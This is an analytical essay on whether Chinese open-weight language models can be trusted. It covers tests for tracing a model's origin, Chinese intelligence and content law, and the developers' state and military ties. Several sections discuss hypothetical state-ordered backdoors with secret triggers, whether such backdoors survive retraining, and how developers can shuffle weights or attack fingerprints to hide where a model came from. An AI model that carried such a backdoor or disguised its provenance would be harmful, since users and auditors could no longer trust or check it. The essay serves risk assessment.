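On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, the head of a Korean start-up, alleged that Solar Open 100B, Upstage's entry in the national project, was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling factors that keep the numbers inside a model within a manageable range. Upstage opened its training records at a public session on 2 January, and Ko apologised on 3 January.

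Two independently trained models could produce a similarity about as high as the one Ko found. Ko measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm factors typically start at 1 and stay positive. For two unrelated lists with the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected similarity is about *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²). If *s* is 18 percent of *m*, that comes to 0.97. The code for running a model is separate from its weights. Upstage did reuse some open-source code of that kind, and it corrected the licence credit, according to Digital Today.

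Testing whether two models are related requires a baseline for how similar unrelated models would look. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) provides one. The internal units in a layer have no natural order, so reshuffling them consistently leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models began from independent random weights, unit 57 in one has no special relationship with unit 57 in the other. The researchers shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the original order matches the second model better than the shuffled orders do. With 999 shuffles, the original order would match best by chance in one of every thousand tests of independent models. On 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the method identified every related pair.

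A developer hiding a model's origin could defeat that version by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up units by how they respond to text. It still works on models disguised this way, and even after individual layers are retrained, but unlike the first test it does not give exact error probabilities. Zeng and colleagues took a related approach in *AWM* (2025) and correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs in their collection, even though some of the related models had gone through trillions of tokens of extra training. These results are excellent, but most of the models tested came from developers who were not trying to hide anything.

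Weight tests also need both sets of weights, and Cursor does not publish Composer's. When a model is available only as a service, a tester has to compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic et al., 2025) compares how often two models continue a prompt with the same token, using unrelated models as a baseline. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations this method flagged were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has roughly 250 times as many. Heavy retraining reduces the similarity between outputs, and a vendor can interfere with the test by changing the model's hidden instructions or filtering its answers.

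Kuditipudi and colleagues use a subtler fingerprint in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and a model derived from another should still show that pattern for the original's training data. They tested more than 40 fine-tunes of open models, and in all but six cases a match that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. But the tester must know the order of the original's training data, and Alibaba and Moonshot do not publish theirs.

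Fingerprints are least reliable when someone is trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues broke ten recent schemes while leaving the models useful. Failing to find a fingerprint in a secretive vendor's product is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't built on a Chinese model. Weight tests can't detect distillation into fresh weights, because no weights are inherited. Signed training records could in principle settle such cases, if vendors kept them.

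### Does distance from the original matter?

Companies often use computing power to measure how far a model has moved from its base. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. According to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was Cursor's own. But both versions started from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Further training lowers Kimi's share of the total computation without showing that any particular behaviour has gone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is now training new models from scratch, which would remove the inherited weights.

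Chen and colleagues offer better evidence that a derivative can move away from its base model's political bias. They updated all of Qwen's weights, over about three months of development, and tested the result for political neutrality. Qwen scored 51.5 percent, an intermediate version called Snowdon 85.3, and the finished large model 97.3. The tests are the company's own, but a change that big is hard to dismiss. A second developer can also introduce new faults. On adversarial safety tests, the score fell from 95.9 for Qwen to 78.8 for Snowdon, before later training brought it back to 93.4.

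Chen and colleagues also argue that after a few generations, each built on the last, dependence on the original open model becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance". That seems right for control over prices and updates. For sabotage, it depends on the chance that a backdoor survives each generation, which nobody has measured. If that chance is *r*, the chance that the backdoor survives three generations is *r*³, which is about 73 percent when *r* is 0.9 and 12.5 percent when *r* is 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge recent work suggesting that some properties from pre-training may resist later changes, but answer that an open-weight developer has little incentive to exploit this. That is a reasonable assumption about a commercial supplier, but critics of Chinese models dispute it.

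Distrust should therefore fall more for some risks than for others. A buyer worried about Qwen's political slant can accept Thomson on the strength of its test results and largely ignore its origins. A buyer who would refuse Qwen for fear of a backdoor has much less reason to trust Thomson, because the neutrality score doesn't show how the model responds to a trigger that wasn't in the test. That buyer should still distrust Thomson a little less than Qwen, since the retraining may have damaged a backdoor, but any larger reduction should wait until someone plants backdoors in a large base model and measures how many survive this kind of retraining.

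## What Chinese law can require of a developer

A Chinese official who wanted a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi would need engineers at Alibaba or Moonshot to build it and keep it secret. Writers who believe the government could force them to usually cite the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in 2018. It was the country's first public law on intelligence work.

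### The text of the National Intelligence Law

A few articles matter most for a model developer.

| Article | Main provision |
|---|---|
| 7 | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and must keep any intelligence secrets they learn. The state protects those who help. |
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. |
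| 11 | The agencies collect intelligence about acts that endanger China's security or interests and involve foreigners. |
| 14 | When doing lawful intelligence work, the agencies may require organisations and citizens to give necessary support. |
| 16–17 | Officials may question people, examine their files, and take over communications equipment, vehicles and buildings. |
| 28–29 | Anyone who obstructs intelligence work or leaks its secrets risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime. |

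English translations differ on how forceful Article 14 is. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) translates the key words as "may demand", while China Justice Observer, a legal information site, uses "may require". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean anything from asking to insisting.

The phrase "according to law" in Article 7 is often left out of the American debate. Fedasiuk, for example, quotes the duty to support, assist and cooperate without it. The phrase might mean that Article 7 requires only the help that some other law already requires, or it might be a stock expression that limits nothing. A company could likewise rely on its "lawful rights" under Article 8 only if another law gave it a right to refuse and some institution would enforce that right.

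The secrecy duty makes a backdoor order harder to detect because an engineer who received one could not lawfully warn customers. The state's promise to protect people who help the agencies would not cover an engineer who exposed them.

The final text does not explicitly mention companies. A draft from May 2017 listed enterprises among those who had to assist, but legislators replaced the list with broader terms such as "organisations". Tanner treats the change as a concession whose practical value is unclear. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, concludes instead that legislators deliberately chose a word that would cover every type of organisation. Under either reading, the law covers Alibaba and Moonshot.

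The law also applies beyond Chinese companies. Carlsson finds that it binds Chinese citizens living abroad and the Chinese operations of foreign firms, though not those firms' foreign parents. It can also be read to cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that Chinese security laws might compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to help with intelligence work (NCSC, 2023). A buyer who distrusts a model solely because of the law's wording would therefore also have to distrust anything that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory contributes to.

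### Two readings

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law marks a shift from defence to offence. The 2014 Counterespionage Law already required organisations to help stop foreign spies and gave officials many of the same powers to enter premises and inspect records. The 2017 law added a duty to help China gather its own intelligence. It does not define "intelligence", and the national interests that intelligence work is meant to protect include economic prosperity and the survival of the governing regime.

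Tanner also finds no safe way to refuse. The law does not expressly let people decline a request, and it punishes "obstruction" without distinguishing it from simply failing to help. A company can complain if an agency exceeds its powers, but perhaps only to the agency itself. The law sets out no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court, whereas American companies have sued over secret demands for information. Chinese lawyers may also hesitate to fight such a case, because rules issued in 2016 punish them for statements the authorities consider a threat to national security.

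Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, reads the law more narrowly in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He doubts that legislators meant Article 7 to make people actively help gather information. Article 7 has no penalty of its own, and the penalties elsewhere in the law are for obstructing lawful intelligence work. He thinks the best guide to what "intelligence work" means is Article 11, which is about investigating foreign-linked threats to China. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University similarly argued in the *Financial Times* that the law permits only defensive work.

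Under the narrower reading, some orders to a model developer look more lawful than others. An order for Alibaba to make Qwen fail inside a foreign power station would fit Article 11 badly, because it would not involve collecting intelligence. An order to make a coding assistant leak passwords would fit better, especially as Article 10 lets intelligence agencies use "the necessary means, tactics, and channels" at home and abroad.

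Daum still accepts that Chinese companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from security officials, but he argues that the difficulty doesn't come from Article 7.

### Power that does not depend on the statute

In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, whose lawyers argued that Chinese law did not empower the government to order backdoors in the company's equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the lack of an express power is little reassurance when no court can be relied on to hold the party and the security agencies to the law.

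In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Cory (2026) likewise finds that China has "no independent judiciary capable of reviewing state data access" and no transparency rule that would reveal when the state had accessed data. He was discussing data, but a company ordered to alter a model would have to turn to the same courts to challenge the order.

Carlsson writes that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice and made little practical difference to Chinese citizens. She says people comply because of custom and the party-state's power over them, and that officials can also pressure someone abroad through family or property in China. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, says the law codified existing practice but also added significant new principles.

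Older statutes support the view that the 2017 National Intelligence Law added little. Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015 already obliged citizens and organisations to give security agencies "necessary support and assistance", as quoted by WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses. Repealing the 2017 law would leave that duty in place, along with officials' power to open investigations, withhold licences and detain executives.

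China would probably have a provision like Article 7 whether or not it intended to tamper with AI models, so the provision is poor evidence of such a plan. The phrase "according to law" and the rights in Article 8 offer little reassurance, because the intelligence agencies could probably get what they wanted without relying on the statute.

The second premise of the argument for distrust, that the state can compel the developer, still holds. Because China's courts are weak and the party-state's reach is extensive, Chinese executives would have great difficulty refusing a determined security agency. Users abroad would have no reliable way to learn of the request. This is true of every developer based in China, from Alibaba to a university laboratory, so it gives a buyer no reason to prefer one Chinese developer over another.

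### No public case of an ordered backdoor

*TikTok* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), says Beijing has a unique ability to make Chinese companies hand over data or change their products. This claim is about what officials could do, and no public case shows them using the National Intelligence Law to make a company alter a product it exports.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee extend the Huawei comparison to network equipment from ZTE and drones from DJI, but they do not cite any equipment that Beijing had ordered someone to alter.

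A case involving Zoom, the American video-call company, comes closer. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China who dealt with the country's police and intelligence services, alleging that he had helped shut down online meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre, including some hosted by people in the United States. China had blocked Zoom in 2019, and the company wanted to return to the market. If the allegations are true, Chinese officials interfered with a product used abroad, but they did so through a local employee and the threat of lost business, and the product belonged to an American company. Ending a meeting on a live service is also much simpler than training a secret trigger into a model.

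Beijing used published law to keep TikTok from being sold. China's export control law bars the sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm without government approval, according to *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025), an article in the UC Davis Law Review. This shows that Beijing will use the law to decide where a Chinese company's technology goes, but it does not show that Beijing will secretly alter that technology.

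The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because the people involved would have a legal duty to keep quiet. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials have ordered a backdoor, and that one such order in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of none would lower the user's estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18 percent. The figures are invented, but the adjustment will be small whenever most orders would stay secret.

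### Malicious programs and security flaws

Some Chinese law appears to forbid backdoors. The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its latest amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 24 states that providers of network products and services "shall not install malicious programs", as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Article 50 applies the same ban to application software. The usual maximum fine for a company is 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), but it rises to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are exceptionally severe.

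Neither article has an exception for programs that the state has requested. But an order from a security agency would put the developer in an odd position, since the same state enforces the ban. The law also mainly covers networks inside China, so it is uncertain whether a foreign user of a downloaded model could benefit from it.

Article 30, by contrast, requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and security agencies when they are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. "Network operators" include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which certainly covers companies that run chatbots. Like Article 7 of the intelligence law, Article 30 states no limits on this assistance. The law's chapter on penalties lists no specific fine for refusing, which again suggests that compliance depends on more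 than the written penalties.

The main addition on AI in the 2025 amendments, Article 20, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The amendments did not create a power to order changes to models.

Separate rules, in force since September 2021, require companies to report security flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with anyone outside China except the product's maker. Critics worry that this gives the authorities a stock of usable flaws before users can protect themselves. Microsoft judged in its 2022 annual security report that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

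In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about security threats, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

How these rules apply to AI models is less clear. A bug in the code that loads a model is an ordinary software flaw, but a backdoor in the weights or a prompt that defeats a model's safety training might not count as one. If they do count, the rules could give officials a backdoor they never ordered. For example, if Alibaba discovered that an outsider had poisoned Qwen's training data, it would have to tell the ministry within two days. Article 24 would also require it to fix the problem and inform users promptly,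 but Alibaba could not recall copies already running abroad. Officials would then know a trigger that still worked on those copies. Reporting the flaw requires far less of the developer than building and concealing a backdoor, and the reporting duty is already public and in force.

### Rules on political content

The rules on political content are openly meant to change what models produce. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or promotes separatism, along with material such as pornography and ethnic hatred.

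China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these principles into measurable targets in February 2024, in a document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and sets tests for both the training data and the finished model:

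- Developers sample each source of training text before collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy".
- Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training text by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers put a sample of 1,000 to the model, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
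- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer.

The limit on refusals means that a developer cannot pass simply by blocking every prompt that mentions politics, because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model has to give acceptable answers, and training is the most dependable way to get them.

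Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a filing procedure before they open to the public. The developer sends its own security assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can test the model themselves, and the agency publishes the names of services that have passed.

### How domestic rules reach foreign users

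The Interim Measures do not appear to cover a model that a developer releases only for use abroad. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A company that posted weights on Hugging Face and ran no chatbot for the public in mainland China would have a good argument that the Measures did not apply to it.

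Most leading developers are not in that position, because they also offer their models to people in China. They can meet the content rules through the training data, through later training that shapes the model's answers, and through a filter on the company's servers that checks prompts and answers. Only the filter is not included when a foreigner downloads the model.

A developer could in principle train one version for China and another for everyone else. But Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which have limited computing power, concentrate on a single flagship model, whereas Alibaba has the resources for a large family of models. Even for Alibaba, a separate foreign version would mean more training and testing for little obvious gain. Developers also have a commercial reason to put the restrictions in the weights. Under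 the 2024 document, companies that build public services on someone else's base model are supposed to choose one that has been through the filing procedure, so a compliant model is easier to sell in China.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release". For example, Perplexity made R1 1776 by removing censorship from downloaded DeepSeek weights, which would have been pointless if all of the censorship had been in a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

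The content rules are therefore evidence for part of the argument for distrust. They show that Chinese developers adjust their models' training to satisfy officials, and that the effects can reach users who didn't ask for them.

A Chinese model's censored answers are evidence that its developer follows the government's content rules, but they are much weaker evidence of sabotage. The government publishes those rules, companies have an obvious reason to comply, and anyone can look for the effects by asking a model about Tiananmen Square. An order to plant a backdoor would be secret, and so would the backdoor's trigger. A developer that follows the content rules might well obey such an order, but its compliance with the rules does not show that anyone has given one.

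### Controls on releasing weights abroad

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

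The draft treats weights more strictly than online services. It covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. Online services are easier for Beijing to control because the technology stays with the company. Foreign governments worried about data are more concerned about online services than weights.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Open releases can evidently continue, and AsiaOne reports that the ministry has promised simpler licensing for them. But Reuters reported in July that officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced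 models.

Webster believes that the government could already stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". If so, the new controls give the government less additional power than they seem to. *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, which draws on interviews, suggests that one reason to legislate anyway is that formal laws let Beijing send signals it can't send through informal pressure.

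Registration still gives officials a regular opportunity to talk to a developer before a model goes abroad. The ministry has described the controls as a way to restrict transfers, not to dictate what the weights contain. But a company waiting for permission to release its flagship model would find an informal request harder to refuse, particularly if it also depended on the state for money, customers or computing power.

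## How Chinese developers differ in their ties to the state

Security officials have much the same legal power over every developer in China, but they deal with each one differently. Alibaba is a shopping and cloud-computing company with shareholders around the world. Zhipu (Z.ai) grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and has taken money from several city governments. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, including start-ups, technology giants and a non-profit research institute. If their ties to the state differ enough, a buyer could reasonably refuse one Chinese model and accept another.

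State entanglement means the links of ownership, funding, contracts, party organisation and personnel between a company and a state. These links matter for different reasons. A state shareholder with a large enough stake can choose directors. If a company relies on cheap computing from a state-owned data centre, officials can threaten to withdraw it. Military contracts bring engineers and officers into regular contact. A Communist Party branch inside a firm lets officials reach staff without going through management, and limits on foreign travel keep those staff where officials can reach them. American restriction lists are a different kind of evidence because they record what American officials have concluded about a company, sometimes from secret material.

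### Five developers compared

The ownership of the best-known developers changed considerably in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, and Moonshot hopes to follow in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reports that DeepSeek completed its first fundraising from outsiders in June. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile invested in Moonshot in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes registration records that later listed China Mobile among DeepSeek's investors. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports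 that all five companies' models feature in Chinese army purchasing notices that the two House committees collected.

| Developer | Notable investors | Reported military link | American restrictions or accusations | Listing or latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yicai Global, Nov 2026: China Mobile, China Telecom and a Citic Securities entity | IANS: a July 2026 notice wanted it for a cyber training range | DHS order, 2026: civilian agencies must remove its products | Yicai Global, Nov 2026: private, worth $91.7 billion |
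| Alibaba (Qwen) | Financial Times, Jan 2023: a state fund took 1 percent of a media subsidiary | IANS: a January 2026 notice wanted servers for a command system that could run Qwen | Reuters, Feb 2026: the Pentagon posted a list of military companies that included Alibaba, then withdrew it | Alibaba's filings: shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
| Zhipu/Z.ai (GLM) | Reuters, March 2025: funds owned by Chinese cities, including Hangzhou | IANS: an October 2024 notice wanted GLM for an office network; visits by people linked to a cyber unit, the latest in August 2026 | House Committee on Homeland Security, Nov 2026: on the Commerce Department's Entity List | China Money Network, Sept 2026: listed, worth $66 billion |
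| Moonshot (Kimi) | China Money Network, May 2026: China Mobile, in a round of over $2 billion | IANS: a May 2026 notice wanted it for an internal network | Defense One, Sept 2026: accused of distilling American models | China Money Network, Sept 2026: private, worth $50 billion |
| MiniMax | Listing documents, Jan 2026: Alibaba, a private company, among the largest | IANS: the same May 2026 notice | Defense One, Sept 2026: accused of distilling American models | Jiang, June 2026: listed, worth $17.7 billion |

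The US Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before sending American technology to a listed company. It doesn't stop Americans from downloading that company's published weights, so Hugging Face's staff could use GLM 5.2 to analyse the July break-in. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies restricts defence contracts with the firms on it.

The measures also do not correspond to who owns each developer. DeepSeek faces the tightest limits on the use of its models, yet Congress ordered those models out of Pentagon systems six months before the company raised any money from outsiders. The severity of Washington's treatment of the five developers mostly reflects how much attention each has attracted.

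### How much state money matters

China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek is small. Yicai Global reports that the investors in the autumn round hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a shared vehicle, and that China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the vehicle's money. That gives China Mobile an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent. The Citic Securities entity holds about the same. Jiang reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control in the June round by putting in around 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. Earlier speculation was that China's main state chip fund would lead that round.

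The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the autumn investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions. That description is compatible with a stake of only 1.3 percent. China Mobile may still have influence beyond its votes, because it builds data centres and DeepSeek needs computing power.

State money is also too common in China to distinguish one start-up from another. State-linked investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 percent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). The figure is four years old, and it doesn't show what share of start-ups have a state investor. Still, a buyer who refused models from any developer with state-linked funding would have few Chinese start-ups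 left to choose from.

The chairmen of the two House committees go further and write that leading developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. One of the report's annexes covers this support. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), however, found in a survey of 13 listed Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, that AI firms there depend heavily on selling shares and borrowing from banks. Rhodium expects any more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips, not to the companies that train leading models. Both accounts could be right, since some of the people buying the shares work for the state and China's largest banks are state-owned. Meinhardt and colleagues write that government support has played a substantial role in the success of open models but is not the only cause and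 may not last.

Subsidised computing is the hardest tie to assign to a particular developer. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres, including some of Alibaba's, that used Chinese chips. Zhipu and MiniMax rent much of their computing from companies of Alibaba's size, so part of the subsidy may reach them without any official deciding to support them.

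Chinese officials have more influence over Moonshot through its planned Hong Kong listing than through China Mobile's investment. Moonshot originally had an overseas holding company, an arrangement that Chinese start-ups have long used to attract foreign investors. It unwound this structure after action by Chinese regulators, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, and China Money Network reports that it had to move its legal home to China to qualify for the listing. Regulators must still approve the $3 billion share sale and can hold it up, a power they would have even if all of Moonshot's shareholders were private.

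### Party branches, travel and local connections

Having a party branch does little to distinguish the five companies, because any large Chinese developer will have one. The party's rules call for a branch wherever three or more party members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. It matters more whether the branch takes part in business decisions, as it does in state-owned companies, but outsiders seldom have good evidence about that in a private firm.

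Officials have also limited travel by people at private companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had stopped two founders of the Singapore-based start-up Manus from leaving China while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. These restrictions are obviously meant to keep talent and technology in China, and they are poor evidence that officials want to alter models. But an engineer who can't leave the country is less able to refuse an order or expose one.

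Some of the accusations against DeepSeek rest on connections that many Chinese companies share. In its April 2025 report, the House Select Committee used corporate filings to argue that DeepSeek's ties to government interests "are significant" (quoted in Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025). It cited ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. CyberScoop adds that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou, which is meant to become China's Silicon Valley. Alibaba has a closer connection to Zhejiang Lab than DeepSeek does, because it co-founded the institute in 2017 with the provincial government and Zhejiang University. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats summarised the report as finding that DeepSeek's owner was "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought".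 Public loyalty to the country's leader is close to a condition of doing business in China, so it reveals little about one founder.

In the 2025 report, the committee also found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That company, China Mobile, now owns small stakes in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. For a business that self-hosts the weights, these stakes matter only if they help officials influence training.

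### What the army wanted to buy

IANS describes five purchasing notices, which together cover all five model families:

- In October 2024, the army wanted GLM models for an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May, it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all running on an internal network with no internet access.
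- On 2 July, it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.
- On 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

A purchasing notice that specifies a model is evidence of what the buyer wants, but it doesn't show that the model's developer won the contract or even bid for it. A computer supplier could download Qwen, install it on a server and sell the server to the army without telling Alibaba. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

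Accusations about military links often fail to distinguish between the army using a model that anyone can download, the company selling to the army, and the army directing the company. Only if the army directs the company can officers decide what goes into weights released abroad. A sale could still matter, because a valued customer can ask for favours and gets to know the engineers. Anyone can use public weights without dealing with the developer. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen and told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. The Chinese military can obtain American models the same way. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from Meta's Llama, a use Meta said it had not authorised.

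The purchasing notices are consistent with the use of public weights, and so is much of what American politicians have said about DeepSeek. In a letter about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP described the developer as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". Engineers could have integrated DeepSeek's models without its help. The chairman also complained in the letter that Nvidia, an American company, gave DeepSeek extensive technical support.

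Some evidence suggests closer dealings with the state, though most of it comes from unnamed officials. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had provided technology services to Chinese army research institutions, a claim Reuters could not verify. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the army technical support and access to customer data. If these allegations are true, both companies have been suppliers to the army, as several American AI companies are to the Pentagon. The allegations do not include army officers choosing what Qwen or DeepSeek learned in training.

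### The visits to Zhipu

The committees' evidence on Zhipu, by contrast, concerns contact with the company itself. According to IANS, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company.

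American intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence. The committees may mean something similar. Their confidence is in the existence of a channel, and they do not report what the visitors discussed. The public version of the annex is less than a page long, although the classified version may contain more.

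At least three explanations fit. The visitors may have wanted technical help running GLM, which the army had been trying to acquire since 2024, on military networks. They may have wanted a better hacking tool. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee note that the American standards agency NIST called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, so a cyber unit would have good reason to want it. Or they may have asked Zhipu to change the weights it releases to everyone.

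The first two explanations would make Zhipu a military supplier and could lead to attacks on foreign networks. Those attacks could hit a company whether or not it ran GLM, so choosing Qwen would not protect it. Only a request to change the public weights would make GLM dangerous to the people who run it, and no public information about the visits supports that explanation over the others.

The visits should still raise a cautious buyer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor a little. A cyber unit that wanted one would need to find suitable engineers, learn how the company trains its models and make the request discreetly, all of which is easier if its people already visit the building. The committees' public evidence on the other four developers concerns purchasing notices and investors, so it is reasonable to examine Zhipu first.

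### Denials

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Alibaba likewise rejected the allegations in the White House memo as false. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That statement does not address what Chinese law permits or what model weights contain.

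Beijing's most detailed recent replies are to the American security agencies' September 2026 accusations of distillation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies also used, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. These statements came more than two months before the committees published their evidence on Zhipu, so they do not respond to it.

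The denials are little help in judging whether a company works secretly for the army. Innocent and guilty companies alike would deny it, since Chinese law would require a guilty one to keep intelligence secrets.

### One level of distrust or several

The case for treating Chinese developers alike is that private companies can't refuse a security agency any more easily than state-owned ones can. Moonshot changed its legal domicile when regulators required it, and officials reportedly barred Manus's founders from leaving China after the company had moved abroad. If private ownership doesn't protect a company from state pressure, a buyer gains nothing by examining who owns it.

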